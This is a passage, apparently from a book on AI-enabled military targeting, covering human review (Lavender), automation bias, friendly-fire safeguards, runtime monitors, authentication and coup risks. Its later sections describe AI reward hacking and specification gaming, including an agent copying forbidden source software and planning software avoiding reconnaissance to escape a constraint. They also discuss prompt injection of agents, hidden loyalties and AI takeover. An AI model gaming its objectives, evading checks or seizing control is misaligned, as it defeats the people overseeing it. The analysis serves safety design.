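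Six reviewers, or even 56, are few compared with the staff of an air campaign, so allowing only 20 seconds per target is usually a choice about staffing and speed. However, trained analysts are scarce, and some targets will move within 20 minutes. Planners can review fixed targets such as bases before a war begins, but these reviews go out of date.

Human review weakens when the software proposes targets faster than people can review them. Five reviewers can together handle 90 targets a day if they spend 20 minutes on each. If the software proposes 100, they can keep up by cutting each review to 18 minutes, but if it proposes 1,000, they have less than two minutes for each. A designer can prevent this by limiting the number of proposals to what the reviewers can handle and by making sure that the system never approves a proposal just because it has waited.

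### Lavender

The best-known account of 20-second reviews comes from Gaza. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said that the Lavender software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned the characteristics of known members, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

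About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of these people and found that 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and processed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian. In the part of the English text that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source describes the staff as a "rubber stamp".

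If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not members. The true number may have been higher. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. An error rate from a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence about people who score below it. At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence workers. Lavender could also mark a man because a militant had given him a phone.

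The officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, whereas it had previously allowed none. It authorised more than 100 for some senior commanders and, according to Abraham, about 300 to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander.

Most of these attacks hit people at home, and other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his house. The information behind an approval could be out of date by the time the bomb fell. In one case a target was at home at eight in the evening, but the air force bombed the building at three in the morning, after he had moved elsewhere with his family. Two other families with children were inside. The software estimated the number of residents by reducing the pre-war figure by the share of the neighbourhood believed to have fled, so a house of ten in a half-empty district counted as five people. To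 save time, nobody watched the house to check. The army also stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants, so officers had no way to learn how often they had been wrong.

Some of the officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time in wartime. B.'s argument resembles Arkin's case for machines without anger, and it has some merit, but the system still marked civilians wrongly, and protecting them required a person to look at the evidence.

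#### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. On the day it appeared, they denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", according to The Washington Times (2024). A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. Under the military's procedures, a person's presence in the database is never enough to make them a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The procedures also require a separate assessment of civilian harm for every attack.

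The two accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender scored people. They could both be partly true on human review, since an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who skip it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The military's statement gives no review times or refusal rates, which would help settle the matter.

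Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. Drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, the New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its conduct remained lawful. According to The Jerusalem Post, a Washington Post investigation found that senior officers had argued about whether the machines' recommendations received enough scrutiny. The NZ Herald reported that the IDF told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation and that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

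Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools in use in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. However, Sylvia (2025) wrote that the IDF had still not allowed access to its systems, so nobody could determine exactly what they do. Sylvia nevertheless judged that the army was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting instead of refining it. The evidence for the 20-second reviews and the 10% error rate still comes mainly from Abraham's anonymous officers.

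### Why people agree with the machine

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may follow a computer's suggestion instead of looking for evidence that might contradict it, a tendency called automation bias. In a classic demonstration published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simple flight simulator with gauges to monitor. Half also had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told this half that the gauges were always right but that the computer might not be.

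When the computer failed to alert them to a problem, the students who relied on it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the wrong advice about 65% of the time. The gauges gave them independent information, but they often didn't check it or act on it.

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested decisions to kill in two experiments with more than 500 participants. Each participant saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall whether one of them was an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant. Its advice was random, but participants changed their answer in most cases when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70%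 to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

These participants had formed their own view before they heard the machine's. Asking reviewers to decide first is therefore not enough to keep the machine from swaying them, at least when the evidence is no longer on the screen. Reviewers who could look at the images again might have resisted better.

A third experiment, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested who is most susceptible. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from brief glimpses, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this effect levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make reviewers more likely to trust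 it too much.

None of these experiments used targeting officers at work. Officers have training and legal duties that students lack, but they also have superiors demanding results, and the software may be right hundreds of times before they see it make a mistake. Officials have described Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, which is consistent with the laboratory findings. The best protection is probably to show reviewers the evidence before the recommendation and to slip known mistakes into their queue so that they have a reason to keep looking.

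### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's revised doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which could move some decisions from human approval to human supervision. Bloomberg News reported in June 2026 that a new chapter on the future of targeting goes further, stating that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also leaves "actions" vague, which matters because an AI that starts a search for missile launchers poses much less danger than one that starts an attack on them.

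The document also warns that forces must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. The Joint Staff said the revision followed a multiyear process and also strengthened the guidance on reducing civilian harm.

The case for letting AI initiate attacks is strongest when waiting for a person would mean losing. A crew under attack by 30 missiles cannot approve 30 shots one at a time. Jamming raises a similar problem over longer distances. Horowitz points out that American forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If every drone had to wait for approval, an enemy with a good jammer could stop the whole fleet from attacking. He adds that autonomy is easiest to justify in "cleaner" surroundings. Recognising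 enemy bombers over the sea is simpler than operating an autonomous tank in a town, which he expects to need much more human oversight.

These arguments do not apply to every target. A headquarters building will still be there in 20 minutes, so a force gains little by attacking it before anyone has checked its records. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Monitoring is riskier still, because attacks go ahead when monitors fall behind, whereas some targets go unattacked when reviewers fall behind under a system of approval.

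The law may not ensure that commanders have a real chance to consider an attack before it happens. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the present approach to sprinting with scissors. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, argue that a machine cannot answer for a killing, so delegating value judgements to one could separate legal responsibility from moral responsibility. A commander would still be legally liable for an attack that they had no real chance to consider.

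The Pentagon has since moved further towards autonomy. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The next day the Army ordered systems including autonomous fires and combat vehicles to be fielded faster, by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. How much a person will control may depend mainly on each system's settings and orders, since the word "autonomous" in a programme's name does not specify it.

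### "In the loop" and "appropriate judgement"

Officials often describe current practice as keeping a human in the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and Hegseth told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Anthropic has insisted that a person make the final decision to use force. The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

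Directive 3000.09 contains no such requirement for other weapons. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, says the omission was deliberate. The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which he explains as an informed decision by an accountable person before force is used. That person can decide hours before the weapon finds a target. According to Just Security, the American mission to the UN said in 2016 that the term was flexible on purpose, since the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

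Horowitz wants officials to stop talking about humans being "in the loop", because the phrase implies continuous oversight, which many ordinary missiles lack. The US government rejects "meaningful human control", the standard many campaigners want, for a similar reason. It instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but critics reply that "appropriate" is vague enough to permit any weapon a military wants to deploy.

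Two cases show how far the standards differ. Suppose a commander sends uncrewed aircraft to shoot down enemy bombers over an empty stretch of ocean. The aircraft have done well in tests and operate under a fixed time limit. No person approves each shot, so there is no human in the loop, but the commander may have exercised appropriate judgement. Now suppose an officer approves a strike on a family home after spending 20 seconds checking that the target is male. A human is in the loop, but it is hard to call the decision informed.

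For attacks on people, or on buildings that may contain civilians, it is safer to require both standards, with enough reviewers to give each target proper attention. Over the open sea, well-tested limits may do more good than a reviewer's hurried approval. The official assurance that a human is always in the loop is weaker than either standard, because the Pentagon could abandon that practice without changing the directive.

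## Keeping the system from harming its own side

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait fired at what its computer displayed as an enemy missile. The target was a British Tornado bomber returning from Iraq, and both airmen died. A person had decided to fire, within the rules of engagement. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Most technical safeguards that protect a force's own side address something that went wrong in these two incidents.

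### The Patriot shootdowns

The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query, received no answer and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes a chain of failures that led to the shooting.

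Engineers had given the computer very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado jet matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

Identification equipment then failed on both the aircraft and the battery. In an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system, a radio sends a coded signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted Mode 4 signal but not the simpler Mode 1 signal, which all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.

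The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have the full picture of the airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had spent little time on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

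Commanders responded by adding a safeguard, which contributed to the second shootdown. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, describes what happened in *Patriot Wars*. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false track resembling a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. A separate control for permission to fire would have let crews ready the launchers without firing.

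The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. The risk was much greater in Iraq, where the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies.

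Patriot did well against actual missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That protected pilots, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Iraq fired no more of them at defended areas, so nobody found out whether the batteries could still have intercepted one in time under the restriction.

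Other changes addressed the separate causes. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired, along with safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data links and more control for operators. The Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer, crews still moved on before becoming proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software. He had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper.

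### What silence means

An IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does little to show that it is hostile. The transponder may have failed, as the Tornado's did, or the crew may have set the wrong code. Airliners have no military codes, and most foot soldiers carry no transponder. Software should therefore treat an object that does not reply as unknown, and require separate evidence, such as a launch that another radar observed, before classifying it as an enemy.

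The Tornado's failure to reply counted towards its classification as a missile. A safer design would have used a reply to rule out an attack but would not have counted silence as evidence for one. However, enemy aircraft do not reply either, and a battery that waits for more evidence may not have time to fire.

Forces can also share the positions of their own units. A vehicle driving at 10 metres a second covers 6 kilometres in ten minutes, so a drone using positions that are ten minutes old would have to keep its attacks more than 6 kilometres from each position, or get newer data.

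### How much room a boundary needs

A boundary on a map protects nobody unless the drone starts turning before it gets there. For a drone flying straight at the boundary, the distance it needs is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (g × tan(bank angle))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The first part is how far the drone flies before it begins its turn, while its software checks the position and it rolls into the bank. The second is the radius of the turn, because once the drone has turned through 90 degrees, it is flying parallel to the boundary and gets no closer.

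At 40 metres a second with a two-second delay, the drone flies 80 metres before turning. In a 45-degree bank, whose tangent is 1, the radius is 1,600 ÷ 9.81, or about 163 metres. The drone must therefore react at least 243 metres from the boundary in still air, even if it knows its position perfectly. Wind and navigation error add to this:

| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Straight flight during the delay | 80 m |
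| The turn | 163 m |
| A wind of 10 metres a second towards the boundary | 89 m |
| Error in the drone's estimate of its position | 50 m |
| Total | 382 m |

The wind pushes the drone 20 metres further during the delay. It adds another 69 metres during the turn, because the drone must turn slightly past parallel before it stops drifting closer. Speed has a larger effect than wind. At 80 metres a second, the drone would need 812 metres even without allowing for wind or position error.

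These margins take up much of a small zone. In a square zone with sides of 2 kilometres, a 382-metre margin leaves an inner square with sides of 1,236 metres, or 38% of the area. If jamming blocked satellite navigation and the position error grew by 100 metres a minute, even the centre would become unsafe after about six minutes. The drone should leave or land before then, so its time limit has to depend partly on how well it can navigate.

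The calculation covers only the drone itself. If the drone carries a bomb, planners must add the distance the bomb travels after release and the blast radius. Otherwise, a drone that stays inside its zone could still kill friendly troops outside it.

### Runtime monitors

The software that flies the drone could contain this rule, but if that software is a large neural network, engineers cannot test everything it might do. They can add a runtime monitor, a simple, separately tested component that takes over when the drone is about to cross a limit. The monitor needs its own position estimate, a reliable switch for taking control, and a manoeuvre that is safe whenever it might start. With those, it can keep the drone inside its boundary even if the main software steers towards the edge.

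The US Air Force has used this idea for years to protect pilots from their own mistakes. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and begins a recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when an allied pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during training, the system rolled the aircraft upright and the pilot survived.

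The collision-avoidance system waits until the last instant to act because interrupting ordinary low flying would annoy pilots, who might switch it off. Air Combat Command therefore says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision, and must then prevent it.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. These figures come from the system's developers, but when a pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is heading for the ground, there is little doubt that it would crash without the system.

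In tests of the X-62A, a modified F-16, AI flies the aircraft while people and simpler software guard against its mistakes. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced in April 2024 that AI had flown the aircraft on 21 test flights. In September 2023 the AI fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, coming within about 600 metres of it. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The result is encouraging for flight safety, but 21 flights are few, the aircraft fired no live weapons, and the safety pilots were experts concentrating on one aircraft.

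Monitors can also conflict. For example, one that pulls a drone up to avoid a hillside may send it into the path of a friendly helicopter. The Air Force has been combining ground and air collision avoidance into one system, which *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) calls the first of its kind.

Auto GCAS's task is much easier than recognising friendly forces because terrain is fixed, mapped and not disguised. A monitor could have stopped a Patriot from firing into a protected air corridor, but it could have identified the object on the radar as a Tornado only if it had information that the battery lacked. Like coded rules of engagement, monitors therefore work best for limits that a machine can measure.

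### Recall and self-neutralisation

A recall order can stop an attack if somebody notices in time that something has changed. Suppose a munition dives at 60 metres a second, takes two seconds to receive and obey an order, and needs 150 metres to pull out. The order must be sent when the munition is at least 270 metres from the target, which is 4.5 seconds before impact. An operator who takes three seconds to recognise a friendly vehicle and press the button must see it at least 7.5 seconds before impact.

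Patriot operators could abort a missile in flight, and an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board knew what the target was, while the crew probably still believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. The ability to abort is of little use to operators who get no new information after launch.

The recall order should also reach the fuse or motor without passing through the software that chooses targets, since that software may have failed. The officer who told the 2023 story of a drone attacking its operator said it was a thought experiment, but ordinary software faults can block an order.

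If no order arrives, a weapon can still neutralise itself after a set time by destroying itself, disarming its fuse or letting its battery run down. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets exact limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If one in ten survives the first mechanism, the backup may fail in only one in 100 of the survivors.

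A drone that destroys itself can injure the people below, while one that only disarms itself leaves explosives and electronics for an enemy to collect. Disarming the drone and landing it in a chosen area is usually safer over troops or towns, but the force may prefer to destroy it over the sea.

### When the link fails

Jamming can disable a weapon that stops when it loses contact, as with the imaginary radar-hunting drone. If a weapon continues instead, nobody can recall it when a ceasefire begins or friendly troops enter the area. The better choice depends on how quickly the information behind the attack goes out of date and how harmful a delay would be.

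| System | Default when the link fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unarmed reconnaissance drone | Finish the planned route and fly home | It cannot attack anybody, and landing early could give it to the enemy. |
| A missile a few minutes from a bunker that people checked just before launch | Continue | The bunker cannot move, and little is likely to change in that time. |
| An armed drone searching for vehicles near troops or homes | Stop searching, disarm and fly to a recovery area | Friendly units and civilians move, so the drone's information soon becomes unreliable. |
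| A ship's gun that has lost contact with the rest of the fleet | Continue against objects flying at the ship, under the control of the crew aboard | Waiting could sink the ship, and the crew can still switch the gun off. |
| An AI agent managing an army's network | Keep existing services running but make no new changes | A mistaken disconnection could cut a headquarters off from its troops. |

Under Directive 3000.09, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lose contact may not select new targets themselves, but they may still attack targets that an authorised operator selected earlier. This rule works better for a bunker than for a lorry, which might have picked up prisoners since the operator selected it. A time limit on each approval would reduce the danger.

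Whatever a system is set to do when it loses contact, the loss should never give it more freedom than it had before. Otherwise an enemy could remove the system's limits by jamming it, and a commander could do the same by switching off the radio.

The isolated Patriot battery had kept its permission to fire in self-defence. That might have been right in a war against a strong air force, because an anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew while they tried to reach headquarters. In Iraq, where almost every aircraft was friendly, a battery with poor communications would have been safer with permission to fire only at ballistic missiles. The same equipment may therefore need different default firing permissions in different wars.

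### False orders, capture and takeover

The imaginary drone accepted only authenticated commands, so that an enemy could not forge them. In a common form of authentication, the sender's equipment calculates a short code from each order and a secret key, and the weapon checks the code before carrying out the order. If anyone changes the order, the code no longer matches. Each order also needs a serial number or an expiry time, or an enemy could record a genuine order to attack and send it again the next day.

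Designers should also assume that the enemy will capture some of the machines. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170 stealth drone. Iran claimed to have taken control of it electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Either way, Iran could study the aircraft. A drone that may be captured should carry only the keys and data for its own mission, erase them when it detects tampering, and hold nothing that would let its captor command the rest of the fleet. Headquarters must be able to cancel a missing drone's keys quickly.

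Software updates need the same protection as orders, because one false update could affect every drone that installs it. A force can require two people in separate offices to approve each update. It can also install the update on a few disarmed machines before the rest.

Language-model agents have an extra weakness because they read text written by outsiders. An enemy could place an instruction in a document or email, and the agent might follow it as if it had come from a commander. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions helps but is not reliable. Limiting what the agent can do after it reads outside material is a firmer safeguard. For example, an agent that summarises captured documents should not be able to change an army's network or send orders to its units.

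### Unlawful orders from the state's own leaders

Authentication confirms that an order came from somebody with the right key, but it does not stop a president or general who holds that key from turning the force on the country's own citizens.

Soldiers provide some protection because they can refuse orders. American service members have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders and may be prosecuted for obeying them. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal can also fail. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing, but the authorities replaced him and the army went in. Refusal is most effective when many people refuse and they cannot all be replaced quickly.

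A force of perfectly obedient machines would remove a coup leader's need to win the cooperation of many people. If 1,000 armed drones need 1,000 pilots, the leader has to persuade or deceive many of them, but if one officer can direct all the drones, the leader needs only that officer.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve the state. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks. The paper's recommended safeguards include buying military AI from several suppliers, testing it for hidden loyalties and making sure no one person controls enough of it to take over.

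These measures divide power among people. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose also designing AI agents to refuse unlawful orders. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves the person they work for. In a fictional example set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill the other candidate. The agents take control of the candidate's self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers. A human team might have refused or told a journalist, and its members could later have testified, but the agents have no fear of prison and someone could erase their memory.

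Under the proposal, the law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Developers would not have to translate each law into code, because language models can read laws in ordinary language. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress fund government agents only if the agents are proven to follow the law before deployment. They insist on this most strongly for domestic powers such as surveillance, policing and imprisonment. *Law-Following AI* would not require agents to obey every law perfectly. It gives priority to the central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and would allow an agent to take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

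The proposal for law-following AI leaves open how certain an agent must be before it refuses, and whose interpretation of the law it should use. A president might argue that interpreting the law for the executive branch is the president's job. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises the technical objection that an agent might appear to follow the law during tests and break it once supervision weakens. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) was not meant to record a consensus.

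A more basic reply is that a weapon that judges its orders is also dangerous. An air-defence battery that wrongly refuses a lawful order could leave a city undefended. An enemy who learns what makes the weapon refuse could use false evidence to trigger a refusal, for example evidence that the commander has joined a coup. If the weapon could also act against commanders it judged illegitimate, its software would determine who governs the country.

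Unquestioning obedience does not remove that last danger. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who use AI to seize power must trust it with that power when they cannot easily use other people to control it. A system with aims of its own could then take over from them.

The danger is smaller if a system may refuse an order but may not actively resist it. An agent that receives an apparently unlawful order could decline it, preserve a record and alert a legal officer or inspector outside the commander's control. It should not warn the target, disable other weapons or choose a different commander. This approach suits agents that plan operations or write orders, because they usually have the relevant documents and an hour's delay rarely leads to deaths.

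A weapon under attack has neither the documents nor the time for a complex judgement, so simpler conditions suit it better. An armed drone could be designed not to arm anywhere over its own country unless two separate institutions had each sent a key. The drone would not have to determine whether a protest was an insurrection. Air defences would need an exception, since they may have to shoot down an incoming missile over a city within seconds. The exception could cover missiles and aircraft without allowing any attack on people on the ground.

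## Why a system told to win may reinterpret its limits

Keys, monitors and recall orders protect a force against accidents, enemy interference and disloyal commanders. They face a different problem when the system itself searches for ways to win. A limit that matters in battle usually rules out something that would help, so a program searching hard for the best plan will often find plans that barely comply with the limit or get around it. It can do this without malfunctioning or being hostile to its makers.

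### Omitted costs, loose wording and learned goals

An objective can leave out something its designers care about. Suppose an army scores its air-defence planning software on the number of incoming objects destroyed, with no credit for saving interceptors. On the first night of a war, the software could earn an excellent score by firing every interceptor at cheap decoys, leaving the capital undefended the next morning.

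A rule can also have a reading that makes winning easier. If a ceasefire order forbids launching attacks after noon, a planner could launch slow drones at 11:59 that reach their targets at 12:30. This is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective or rule while defeating its purpose. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

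Training can produce the wrong goal even when the objective and the rules are sound. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, because going right had always earned the reward. Similarly, a drone that trained only in exercises where every vehicle in the zone was hostile might have learned to attack any vehicle in the zone. More exercises of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

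Designers can add a missing penalty to the objective or rewrite a loose rule, but neither helps when the system has learned the wrong goal, because the written instructions may already be correct. That problem requires different training, or limits the system cannot change.

An agent that is rewarded for exploiting a loophole in one exercise can carry the habit into a task whose rules have no loophole. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded for a correct answer, which made similar behaviour more likely later.

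### What a penalty allows

Suppose that planning software earns points for winning a battle and loses points for each civilian death it expects. It picks the plan with the highest score:

score = value of a win × chance of winning − penalty per death × expected deaths

Suppose plan A wins 70% of the time and kills no civilians, while plan B wins 80% of the time and is expected to kill 20. If a win is worth 1,000 points and each civilian death subtracts 3, plan A scores 700 and plan B scores 800 − 60, or 740, so the software picks plan B.

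The two plans score the same when the penalty equals the value of the extra success divided by the extra deaths. Here that is 1,000 × 0.10 ÷ 20, or 5 points a death, so the software picks plan A only above that figure. But the break-even point rises with the value of a win:

| Value of a win | Penalty per death | Plan A | Plan B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 700 | 740 | B |
| 1,000 | 5 | 700 | 700 | Tie |
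| 1,000 | 6 | 700 | 680 | A |
| 10,000 | 6 | 7,000 | 7,880 | B |
| 10,000 | 50 | 7,000 | 7,000 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 60 | 7,000 | 6,800 | A |

If a headquarters multiplies the value of winning a battle by ten, it weakens the protection of civilians even if the penalty for each civilian death stays the same. An inspector who checked only the penalty would see no change. Approval should therefore cover the ratio between the two values. If each death deducts 5 points, a certain win worth 1,000 points offsets 200 civilian deaths, and an officer who saw the setting in that form might refuse to sign it.

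The score also depends on the estimate of deaths. If a win is worth 1,000 points and the penalty is 6 points per death, the software rejects plan B when it expects 20 deaths but chooses it when it expects 16. A program that produces both the estimate and the plan may learn to underestimate deaths if its training rewards only victories. A separate program or team should therefore estimate the deaths.

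This objective also ignores deaths on the system's own side. Suppose plan C uses a friendly company as bait, wins 85% of the time and gets 40 of the company's soldiers killed. It scores 850 and beats both other plans because the objective penalizes only civilian deaths. If the objective also subtracted 6 points for each soldier killed, plan C would score 610 and come last.

Under a hard constraint that rules out any plan with more than five expected civilian deaths, the software discards plan B before comparing scores, even if a win is worth a million points. Penalties are still useful for ranking the remaining plans, for example by damage to roads. Almost every attack carries some risk to civilians, so a constraint that allowed no risk would forbid nearly all attacks, and somebody has to choose a ceiling above zero. A planner could get under a ceiling of five by splitting an attack with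 eight expected deaths into two attacks with four each, which is another reason to limit total expected deaths as well as deaths per strike.

### A rule that rewards not looking

A constraint can also give the system a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the rule removes every plan that would kill "known civilians". The 20 expected deaths in plan B come from an even chance that 40 people are sheltering beside the target. A reconnaissance drone could show whether they are there.

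If the software sends the drone, half the time it finds nobody and carries out plan B, which wins 80% of the time. The other half of the time it finds the civilians and must use plan A, which wins 70% of the time. On average it wins 75% of the time and scores 750. If it does not send the drone, it gets a higher score of 800, because there are no known civilians and the rule permits plan B.

Nobody has to program this evasion. The software only compares 800 with 750, and it could reach the higher figure by sending the drone to another task or scheduling the strike before the next satellite pass. An officer who reviewed the plan would correctly conclude that it involved no known civilians. People take the same shortcut under pressure. In Abraham's account of the war in Gaza, nobody watched the houses of junior militants before a strike because watching took time. Arkin's ethical governor has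 the same weakness because its prohibitions apply only when the system has detected something to protect.

Changing the default reverses the incentive not to look. If the software must treat every unchecked building as occupied, it can no longer choose plan B without looking. It then scores 700 with plan A, or 750 if it sends the drone first, so looking gains it 50 points. The legal presumption of civilian status and the duty to verify targets also encourage checking.

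The word "checked" is another weak point, because a single night-time photograph of a roof might satisfy it but would rarely show anyone. The rule should state what a check must be able to show, such as people entering or leaving during the past six hours. Someone other than the planner should decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### When an order to stop gets in the way

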